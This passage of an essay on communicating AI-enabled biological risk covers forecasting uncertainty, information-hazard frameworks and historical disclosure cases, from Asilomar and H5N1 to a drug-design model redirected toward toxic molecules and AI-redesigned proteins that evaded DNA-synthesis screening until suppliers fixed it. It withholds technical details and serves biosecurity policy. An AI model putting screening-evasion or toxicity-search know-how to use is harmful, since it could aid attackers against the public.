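Some specialists would rather not put a percentage on an event that has never happened, such as an AI-enabled epidemic. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the research behind estimates of AI-enabled biological risk as "nascent, often speculative in nature". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell climate authors not to give a probability or confidence level for quantities whose causes scientists understand poorly, but to describe the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement instead.

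Experience will not quickly correct a bad estimate. If the true yearly risk were 0.3%, a decade without an epidemic would be 97% likely, and at 1.5% it would still be 86% likely. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely help anyone choose between the two forecasts, even though they differ fivefold. People also tend to repeat a figure such as 0.3% without its caveats, which makes a forecast look like a measurement.

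The forecasters' record also supports the critics. Most participants in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, when it was about to do so. In the later survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with chatbots to complete the core tasks of the wet-lab trial, but 5% did. Because forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated how much it would help in the lab, policymakers can't simply adjust their estimates of the larger risk up or down.

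Forecasters can reply that policymakers still assume some probability when they make a decision, even if no one states it. A government that spends nothing on synthesis screening has acted as if the risk were small, and that assumption is easier to challenge when it is written down. ODNI similarly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the chance of being wrong, and to state their judgments clearly enough for others to check their accuracy.

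Forecasters can also be tested on questions whose answers will be known sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, including 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, which does not show that either group was accurate. On the wet-lab trial, superforecasters expected 16% of the chatbot group to succeed and virologists expected 40%, and the superforecasters were much closer to the actual result.

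This reply has some merit, but skill on near-term questions has so far done little to settle how likely a major outbreak is. The 15 people who predicted the trial best put the risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That gap is far smaller than the 200-fold spread among forecasters.

The stronger case is for giving numbers as a record of opinion, with their spread, and only where a decision depends on the size of the risk. A budget office weighing vaccines against model testing needs some magnitude, however rough. A legislator deciding whether developers should report their test results may need to know only that the evidence is limited and that experts disagree. For the budget office, a writer might put it like this:

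Forecasters disagree widely about the chance that people will, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate among 77 forecasters asked after mid-2025 was 3 in 1,000. A quarter said 1 in 20,000 or less, and a quarter said 1 in 100 or more. These are judgments, and there are too few past cases to check them against.

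## Deciding which details to withhold

Officials who read a forecast often want to know how the harm would happen, so before publishing, a writer has to work out which details readers need and which of those could help an attacker.

### How true information adds to a risk

Much of the vocabulary on this subject comes from *Information Hazards*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). The paper lists the ways spreading true information can cause harm but does not weigh those harms against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

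A general idea can be hazardous if a capable person could work out the rest. People who learn that someone has built a nuclear bomb, for example, know that the effort can succeed. Details such as a blueprint help people who already have the idea. A warning creates an attention hazard when it makes information that is already public stand out. Bostrom points out that attackers have countless ways of doing harm and must search for the best one, so a writer who singles out a promising option shortens the search.

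Facts can also become more dangerous when someone collects them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a harmful project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. By the same reasoning, an expert who gathers scattered public facts may complete a puzzle that no single source would have solved. Chatbots can now do some of this gathering for anyone, but an attacker can still learn from an expert's selection which facts are correct and which matter.

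The table separates the four cases with an invented example, the ordering of office supplies at the fictional Larkfield Laboratory.

| Case | What the writer adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A possibility the reader had not considered | People could order supplies in a colleague's name. |
| Detail | Specifics that someone needs to act on the idea | Larkfield's system asks only for a staff number. |
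| Attention | A signal that a known option is promising | A press release calls the system Larkfield's weakest point, which its staff already knew. |
| Assembly | Scattered facts in one place | A guide combines Larkfield's staff list, ordering rules and delivery times, all already online. |

Writers often defend a passage by saying that everything in it is already public. If the information is easy to find, that is a fair answer to worries about revealing an idea or a detail. But the passage may still draw attention to the information or gather scattered pieces of it in one place.

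### Why openness and secrecy do not form one scale

Much biological information is useful to both defenders and attackers, and most of it builds on published work, so nobody can sort it neatly into safe and dangerous categories. Lewis and colleagues therefore think it is too simple to treat disclosure, as people often do, as a trade-off between openness, which helps science, and secrecy, which protects the public.

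The danger of publishing a finding also depends on who the likely attackers are. A state may exploit a finding that a lone terrorist could not use. But a sophisticated state has probably made the discovery already or soon will, so publication may help defenders more than attackers. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easily discovered fact can be risky, because many of them would never have found it themselves.

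Which details to withhold depends on the AI-bio risk being described. A writer explaining how AI could lower barriers for unskilled people should watch for practical details those people lack. If the writer is explaining how AI could raise the ceiling on what skilled attackers can do, even a general idea may be enough for such an attacker.

Secrecy can also backfire. Scientists who do not know about a danger may stumble into it, and defenders cannot prepare for it. Lewis and colleagues add that a late, public attempt to suppress a finding advertises it and shows attackers what experts fear most. They offer three rules, drawn from disputes over mousepox, influenza and botulinum research:

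1. Anticipate the hazard before starting the work, when it is still possible to change the question or plan a restricted report.
2. Compare how much the information would help good actors and bad ones.
3. Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

A writer can ask what a detail adds to widely available information and whether it replaces money, skill or equipment that attackers lack. The answer may change, because a technique that few people can afford today may soon be cheap. Where the hazard is unclear, Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution, since underestimating a grave danger does more harm than overestimating it. That advice needs a limit, because a nervous author could use it to justify withholding almost anything. Lewis and colleagues themselves think that excessive caution hampered the assessment of the botulinum finding.

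The third rule from Lewis and colleagues allows options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A writer can check who gets access, avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a finding, or use technical language that outsiders find hard to follow. Lewis and colleagues concede that such language may not stay obscure as science becomes more accessible. It now offers little protection, because a chatbot can explain it.

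### Scoring an item

These rules still leave a writer to judge each item. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of forms for making that judgment. The team developed the forms for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and has to decide how much of its own research to publish. The framework is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, though the team tested it on invented scenarios and existing RAND projects.

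Part I usually takes under half an hour, and the project leader completes it along with the research proposal. The leader assesses whether the project might produce hazardous information, who could misuse it, how severe the harm might be and what benefits the work offers. If there is no such hazard, the leader can stop after the opening question. Part II takes about an hour, and the team completes it within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. The team repeats both parts at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

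In Part II, the team scores four questions about likelihood from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). It then scores four questions about consequences, on matters such as preventing, detecting and tracing misuse, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set, converts the averages into "anchored" scores and looks up the pair on a five-by-five matrix, where each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

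| Risk group | Action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction. |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive data. |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them. |
| Critical | Do not do the research. |

The organisation's leaders consider the matrix, the written answers and the benefits. In difficult cases, they can convene a review board that includes outside experts. The leaders still make the final decision, so the board cannot stop the organisation from publishing.

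To see how the scoring works, suppose a report on laboratory management names Larkfield and explains that anyone with a staff number can order supplies in a colleague's name. The author scores the likelihood questions 3, 4, 3 and 2, which average 3. The worst outcome is an unwanted order of printer paper, so the consequence scores are 2, 2, 3 and 1, which average 2. If these averages are used as the anchored scores, Atanda and colleagues would put the item in the intermediate group, so the author can publish the report but should remove the hazardous detail.

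The author rewrites the passage:

Some laboratories do not check who has placed an order. Managers should ask staff to confirm each one.

Readers can no longer tell where the trick would work, so the likelihood score falls to 1. The consequence score stays at 2, because a false order at Larkfield would cause as much trouble as before. The author tells Larkfield about the trick privately and waits for it to add a confirmation step, which would catch a false order the same day. That reduces the consequence score to 1. Both scores are now at their minimum, so the item is low-risk and the author can publish the general version.

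Omitting Larkfield's name disadvantages its funders, who will not learn from the report that the laboratory had a problem. But the recommendation to managers is just as convincing without the name, which is a good sign that the report did not need it.

Averages can hide a serious concern. Likelihood answers of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, even though one of them is the highest possible score. The likelihood scale is also coarse. Atanda and colleagues adapted it from ODNI's seven probability bands by merging the two lowest and the two highest, so a score of 1 covers any probability up to about 20%.

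Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that grouping small probabilities together can hide enormous differences in expected harm. They recommend particular care, and perhaps a direct calculation, for unlikely but severe events. Most outcomes that worry AI-bio risk specialists are unlikely but severe, so the matrix is more useful for sorting routine details than for deciding the gravest cases.

### What the al-Qaeda letter shows

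The best-known evidence that a warning attracted an attacker is a 1999 letter by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that the weapons were simple to produce.

Writers disagree about the form of the document. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) calls it an email and cites a 2004 article in The Atlantic by Alan Cullison, a journalist who had bought a computer looted from al-Qaeda's office in Kabul. Leitenberg (2006), an arms-control researcher writing in the Los Angeles Times, says it was on a captured floppy disk.

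Cullison and Higgins first reported on the computer in the Wall Street Journal, in *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (2001). ArtsJournal (2004), summarising Cullison's later article, reports that al-Zawahiri was the computer's main user and that it held nearly a thousand text documents. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that, according to the Journal, US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. It adds that an intelligence official separately told the Associated Press that al-Qaeda appeared to have used the computer.

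The letter is therefore good evidence of what al-Zawahiri told a colleague, but weaker evidence of why al-Qaeda wanted these weapons. Harmouch (2026), in the Washington Quarterly, emphasises al-Qaeda's long-standing ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Its leaders considered acquiring them an obligation, and bin Laden called it a religious duty. Both explanations could be true. A group that already wanted to kill on a large scale may have noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept talking about them, in which case the warnings affected its choice of weapon more than its intentions.

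Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda used published scientific papers to set up a rudimentary laboratory, though its plans did not lead to an attack. They cite the episode as an example of the danger of publishing detailed methods, whereas Lewis and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's programme as a case in which a warning backfired.

Leitenberg makes a much broader claim, calling official exaggeration of the threat "almost certainly the single major factor" in provoking terrorist interest in biological weapons. One letter cannot support a claim about terrorist groups in general. Lewis and colleagues offer a second case. Between the world wars, a public ban on biological weapons suggested to Japan that Western powers thought them useful, and Japan began its own programme.

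These cases show that a warning can attract an attacker, but not how often this happens. Groups that read a warning and ignore it leave no record, and nobody can count the attacks that warnings helped prevent. The letter also appears in many discussions of information hazards, which can make a single case look like a pattern.

According to al-Zawahiri, the claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Qaeda's attention. This lends some support to the concern that exaggerated warnings encourage attackers. A biosecurity expert whom 80,000 Hours interviewed anonymously similarly thinks that stories about a garage weapon that kills a billion people are far more inspiring than an honest description of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught.

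### The case for telling people more

80,000 Hours published 11 experts' answers on managing information hazards, and several thought the field too secretive. One had struggled even to define the problem they were working on because colleagues would not explain it. This expert thought a few people with similar backgrounds, meeting in private, were likely to overestimate or underestimate a risk. Economists, engineers and social scientists might notice the group's mistakes if they could see its arguments.

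Secrecy also gives power to the people who hold the secrets. Another expert said that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence in biosecurity, and that their reasoning, where the expert could check it, contained too many errors to justify that much trust. Anyone who suspects that a secret threat assessment is wrong has no way to show it.

Defenders may lack information as well. According to a third expert, the US government does not tell the people who screen DNA orders about every sequence it considers dangerous, even though they are supposed to stop dangerous orders.

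Withholding details also makes it harder for officials to judge a request. If advisers ask a health minister for a costly stockpile of protective equipment but will not describe the outbreak it is for, the minister cannot compare the request with one for new hospitals. The minister can agree only by relying on the advisers' reputation, and if the minister refuses, the advisers cannot use their best argument. One expert favours publicising many vulnerabilities because most of them need money and political action and "usually don't fix themselves".

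Crawford, Adamson and Ladish make a related criticism in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in the field. They say people cut off conversations about biological risk by invoking information hazards even when the information is already available. Talented newcomers may then conclude that nobody is working on the problem, and the discussion may move to places with fewer rules.

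Gregory Lewis, the 2018 paper's lead author, replied on the forum that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion. Governments and other powerful institutions have interests in the subject, and a clumsy public remark can lose their support for a proposal. One of the 80,000 Hours experts likewise said that officials who avoid accusing a country of having a weapons programme usually do so for diplomatic reasons. These may be good reasons, but calling them "information hazards" wrongly presents a political choice as a safety measure.

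### The case for telling people less

A writer who withholds a detail can publish it later, but nobody can take it back once it is published. Withholding also works only if everyone who knows the detail does it. Bakerlee and Alexanian imagine 25 people who independently discover the same hazard. If 24 keep quiet and one publishes, the hazard still becomes public. The person most likely to publish may be the one who most underestimates the danger, so the guidance is to consult others first.

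Some authors reason that someone else will reveal the information anyway. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that this may take a long time. Darwin had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, even though it seemed obvious once people heard it.

They estimate the value of delay using a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over 30 years. If the design isn't published now, it will still become widely known in ten years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Publishing it now increases the exposure to 30 years. If the risk grows in proportion, the risk from the design rises from 5% to 7.5% of the original total.

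That increases the total risk by a fortieth, so a 10% risk would become 10.25%. Bakerlee and Alexanian describe the increase as 2.5 percentage points, which would turn 10% into 12.5%. Their figure would be right only if the design had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. The calculation also leaves out what defenders might achieve with ten more years to prepare. Even so, early disclosure can do real harm when the danger is severe and hard to defend against.

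Bakerlee and Alexanian expect many biological threats to be like this. A software company can usually fix a flaw once someone reports it, but nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system that way. They also think knowing about a specific threat would seldom change what defenders should do, because cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and adaptable vaccines are useful against many threats.

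Experts may also misjudge what attackers know, because people who have studied a subject for years forget that its basic ideas were once new to them. Crawford and colleagues complain about secrecy but accept that biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than the people they worry about, and probably more numerous. Researchers could therefore produce dangerous ideas that attackers would not think of alone. One of the 80,000 Hours experts was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how someone could misuse it.

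Experts who favour publicising vulnerabilities can argue that attackers able to use a new finding can read the scientific literature for themselves, and that those who learn of it only from a warning will lack the skill to act on it. This argument was stronger before chatbots. If AI lowers barriers, it does so by helping people who have an idea but lack the skill to carry it out. Someone who believes AI is doing this cannot also rely on attackers' lack of skill to make publication safe.

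Advocates of openness and advocates of caution disagree less about high-level accounts than about new research. Even the advocates of openness want people to share information responsibly, and the expert who couldn't get colleagues to explain the problem distinguishes between telling a small circle and issuing a press release. Bakerlee and Alexanian, who favour caution, agree that it is "awful" for the quality of people's thinking. They wrote their guidance for newcomers in discussion groups, and they accept that it is sometimes right to carefully tell people who can build defences.

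They also advise that it is generally safe to discuss how well chatbots provide information about known weapons and how researchers measure this, but they are wary of discussing whether chatbots can suggest new ones. A writer can therefore usually describe in some depth the evidence on whether AI lowers barriers to known weapons, but should say less about whether it raises the ceiling of harm by suggesting new ones.

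Officials can usually judge a policy without knowing how to carry out an attack. Writers should therefore withhold technical details by default, but be open about the quality of the evidence, including negative results and disagreements. If a request depends on a detail that the writer cannot publish, an independent reviewer should examine it and tell the official whether it supports the request.

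### A review procedure

A small team could use the following procedure to apply these ideas to a report, briefing or talk, without needing a permanent committee.

1. **Plan for sensitive material.** Before starting, list the claims the document will probably make and the evidence each one needs. Decide who will settle disputes about what to publish.
2. **Test each sensitive passage.** Check it for ideas, details, attention and assembly. One of the 80,000 Hours experts asks whether sharing is necessary to inspire action, whether the recipient has the power to act and whether the recipient can be discreet. If any answer is no, this expert thinks hard before going further.
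3. **Ask a second reader.** Choose someone who knows biosecurity but has no stake in publication, and contact them before circulating the draft. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people not to put sensitive details in the first message. The reader should see the whole document and the organisation's related publications, because two harmless reports may be hazardous together.
4. **Divide the material by audience.** Give each group only what it needs for its task.
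5. **Write a public version that can stand alone.** Readers should be able to follow its argument without the restricted material.
6. **Keep a record.** Note what the team removed, why, who decided and when to look at the decision again.

The table suggests how to divide the material.

| Audience | What to share | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| The public and journalists | Who might cause harm, how AI changes that, how sure experts are and what could reduce the risk | Open publication |
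| Officials deciding on a measure | Also the stage of work it affects, its limits and the strength of the evidence | A briefing, with written material that would do little harm if it leaked |
| Specialists who build or check defences | Also the details that their particular task requires | Managed access for named, vetted people |

One of the 80,000 Hours experts already tailors material in this way, but suggests that communication with the public might have to leave out misuse entirely. That goes too far for AI-bio risk, because citizens cannot form an opinion about a law against misuse if nobody mentions misuse to them.

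Managed access has limits. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that it is hard to judge who is trustworthy, and that people who passed official vetting have betrayed secrets or handled them carelessly. An expert who advised Atanda and colleagues said that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even when only those who need it are supposed to see it. Teams should therefore include in the restricted version only what its readers need. Researchers outside government may also have nowhere to send a sensitive finding. An 80,000 Hours expert who works in government wants them to have safe channels for this, and a team should find such a channel before it has a sensitive finding to report.

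The public version should not show readers where the gaps are. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, so a blacked-out paragraph or a remark about "the most dangerous step" can itself create an attention hazard. Saying nothing about the omissions would mislead honest readers, however. One general note can cover the whole document:

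We have left out some technical details. Two specialists who did not work on this report have seen them and agree that they support its conclusions.

The note is useful only if it is true, and it is more convincing if the specialists allow the team to name them.

The record also needs care, because a full list of what the team removed would be a guide to its most hazardous material. It should identify each passage without repeating it. An entry for the Larkfield report might read:

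A laboratory's name and a description of a weakness in its ordering system were removed from page 12 because the detail could help someone misuse the system and the recommendation does not depend on it. The author and the second reader agreed on the removal. The laboratory knows about the weakness. The decision is due for review in six months.

Teams should record political, commercial and diplomatic reasons for withholding a detail separately from safety reasons, so that later readers can tell them apart. The review date lets teams reconsider each decision, since new technology can make an old detail more dangerous, and details of a weakness may no longer need protection once it has been repaired. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions consider publishing anonymised summaries or overall figures from these records. Outsiders could then see how often an organisation withholds information,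 and why, without seeing the information itself.

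## How earlier warnings in biology were disclosed

Since the 1970s, biologists have had to decide what to disclose about dangerous work, usually without a written procedure. Some held back experiments or data, and others published everything and argued about it afterwards.

### Pausing the work instead of the paper

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether the altered organisms could endanger public health. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in handling biological risks.

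Scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns about certain experiments public. *A Controversy On Tape* describes the open letter that followed in Science and Nature in 1974, named after the Stanford biologist Paul Berg. Its signatories called for a voluntary halt to those experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks.

The Asilomar meeting took place in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised it, whereas states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. Lawyers, physicians and journalists also attended the meeting. The participants agreed that researchers should include containment in the design of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. They also sorted experiments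 into classes, each with its own level of containment.

The scientists had held back experiments, which they could resume later, and had let journalists hear them argue. Their motives were partly defensive. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on their field. Other scientists worried that caution would hinder research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier Asilomar meeting where Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would leave fewer grants and delay progress against cancer. He thought scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

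Scheffler (2025) concluded in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation around Boston, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, enabled the industry instead of hindering it. But containment mainly protects against accidents and does little to stop someone who intends to release an organism.

### Findings that arrived before a plan

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Other scientists feared that someone might alter a related human virus in the same way. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

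The main argument began after publication, when the paper could no longer be withdrawn. Some critics thought the finding could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution thought the researchers could have predicted the result and should not have done the experiment. Supporters credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs. That was a real benefit, but a private warning to the drug researchers might have achieved it too. Stories also circulated about scientists who had destroyed virus stocks after a worrying result and published nothing. If these stories are true, the public record of such findings is incomplete.

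Ten years later, two teams with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for influenza in people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. People rarely caught H5N1, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives these figures and notes that they are disputed because mild cases may go uncounted.

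Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes this phrase in its account of the headlines that followed. Both teams had sent their papers to journals, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal power over publication. The board had proposed a framework for overseeing such research in 2007, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the government had still not officially responded.

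In December 2011, the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). Authorised researchers would still have received them, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. In January, about 40 influenza researchers began a pause in their work that was planned to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

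In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government asked the board to review revised versions of the papers. In March, the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

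The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and had found redaction impractical. Ken Berns, a member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good way to send the details internationally to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the task. By then, months of publicity had revealed which finding the experts feared. The government later added checks on proposals before funding them, but Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, found still no consensus on how to oversee such work.

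In 2013, researchers who had found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin asked a journal to publish their two papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. They believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it. The editors agreed to the request because no treatment was available.

But the decision also limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that the toxin resembled known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Their reassessment appeared about two years after the original papers, and the sequence became public once the toxin had proved treatable. The discoverers had withheld the sequence because of a claim that other scientists needed to check. Sharing it privately with a few antitoxin laboratories might have corrected the error sooner.

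### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The first widely known warning that involved AI came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company. Its staff had never thought about the misuse of their software until 2021, when Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited them to speak about it. For the talk, they changed a model that normally avoids toxic molecules to favor them instead. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those weapons.

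Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result in 2022 but withheld details of their method that the journal's reviewers could see. Ekins, the company's head, says in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez approved the paper before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut more details from the text, which the team had already censored. After five months, the journal published the paper by accident, before telling them.

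Officials quickly noticed the research. Ekins lists a discussion with White House staff that March, talks to arms-control bodies and a telephone call from the FBI. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author who had also helped write the 2014 critique of "biology made easy", said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development". Her university, King's College London, presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug designers in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

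The figure of 40,000 molecules became better known than what it meant. Tech Brew (2022) wrote that such algorithms "can easily be inverted to develop bioweapons", although the study was about chemicals. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition put that figure and the six hours in the headline of *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons").

Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but did not show that these molecules are toxic. The 40,000 are predictions that passed a threshold, so a stricter threshold would have given fewer. The six hours cover only computing time, not the years specialists had spent building such models. Neither figure indicates whether anyone could produce any of the molecules.

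A critic, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, mocked the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "as if we didn't already have enough of them". It is a fair point about motive, since attackers have never lacked known poisons to choose from. An accurate short version of the result would be:

In 2021, specialists redirected an existing drug-design model to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it listed 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic. Nobody made or tested the new molecules on the list, so it does not show that anyone could produce a weapon.

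Ekins seems unsure about the decision. On his closing slide, he notes that publication led to more engagement with the danger, then asks, "should it have even happened?"

### Telling suppliers before the public

Microsoft researchers found a weakness in DNA screening that other companies could partly fix. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer, asked whether AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss them. In simulations, most of the rewritten versions might have evaded screening. *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the experiment was done only on computers, so it did not establish that the rewritten proteins would still be harmful.

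Horvitz and Wittmann went to the heads and chief scientists of two large DNA suppliers, then brought in companies that make screening software. Jake Beal, one of their new colleagues, asked whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to join the discussion, and that everyone else could be told later. The group worked confidentially on a fix for ten months, following the computer security practice of keeping a flaw quiet until a repair is ready.

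Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the company delayed public disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the fix. A preprint followed in December 2024, and the paper appeared in Science on 2 October 2025. Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, and others wanted restraint.

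The team settled on managed access, in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers according to hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The team also planned for releasing material once the danger has passed and for finding another custodian if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

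The H5N1 board could not find a mechanism like this in 2012. One weakness is that IBBIS helps decide who can check the study, and one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote it. A committee independent of the project would give sceptics more reason to trust its refusals.

The repair was also incomplete. Nabi reports that the updated software caught 97% of the rewritten proteins, and that the researchers do not expect comparing sequences to be enough in future. The fix cannot help where suppliers do not screen orders. Nabi still cites the study in the same essay as proof that current defences "are failing", so a reader could easily miss that the team had announced the flaw together with a repair that mostly worked. Anyone publicising a repaired flaw should mention the repair in the first sentence, because later writers may repeat little else.

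### A warning years ahead of the capability

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror organisms should not be created.

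The warning's 38 authors feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators could not control them. The bacteria might then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Earlier enthusiasts had expected mirror organisms to be safe because they would be so separate from other life. One was George Church, who promoted the idea in a book he wrote with Ed Regis, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Church is also one of the warning's authors.

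His participation made the warning more credible, as did that of other researchers whose long-term goal had been to create mirror bacteria. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risks were serious. The group worked in nine countries and in fields ranging from immunology and ecology to planetary science.

The group published a short article in Science and a technical report, which the J. Craig Venter Institute said was 300 pages long. It also supplied a version of the article with references to the relevant parts of the report. Officials could read the short article, and specialists who doubted a claim could find the evidence for it in the report. Writers on AI-bio risk could do the same, with managed access for supporting material too hazardous to publish.

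Adamala and colleagues wrote that the capability to create mirror bacteria was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments, and that they "cannot rule out" the worst scenario. They were firmer in recommending that governments and institutions not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. They opposed new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, some of which may become medicines. They also asked other experts to challenge their analysis.

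The group had no authority to impose any of this, so it arranged meetings. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, list much of what followed:

- **January 2025:** The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting, and the US Congressional Research Service published a briefing.
- **May to September 2025:** Researchers and policy specialists met at a Carnegie Endowment workshop and at conferences in Paris and Manchester.
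- **September 2025:** Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations.
- **February 2026:** NTI and a Chinese arms-control association jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life.
- **March 2026:** The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a briefing.

*Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that Japanese researchers who build synthetic cells also held a symposium on regulation. A speaker from the fund that the warning's authors had set up to continue the discussion told them that mirror life might be possible within 10 to 30 years. All this is a quick response to a danger that does not yet exist, but it consists mostly of meetings and statements. In October 2026, MacKenzie and colleagues were still writing about international legislation as a future possibility.

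*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, from May 2026, notes that discussion of mirror bacteria has concentrated on dangers, and argues that the technology also offers exciting opportunities. Adamala and colleagues had already answered part of this argument by pointing out that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

Experts at the British meeting observed that nobody will understand many of the risks of mirror life unless it is created, which makes the central claim hard to test safely. *Microbial Primer*, published in October 2026, accepts that many uncertainties remain but suggests indirect tests, such as studying how ordinary bacteria cope with mirror nutrients. Those tests could strengthen or weaken the warning without creating mirror life. The British experts also noted that people with bad intentions could ignore any international agreement.

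The warning could itself attract people who might misuse it, because it publicly described a possible catastrophe that few had considered. The case for publishing it is that hardly anyone could act on the idea for years, while governments and funders could start closing off the route to it at once. Publication would be harder to defend if a small group could use the idea next month.

Retelling has already made the warning sound stronger. MacKenzie and colleagues describe the Science article as justifying why mirror life could pose an "existential threat", a phrase that does not appear in the article. McCarty and Moorhouse opened *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, published the same day as the article, with the technical report's language about extinctions, but they also told readers that the risks were uncertain.

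### What the better-handled cases share

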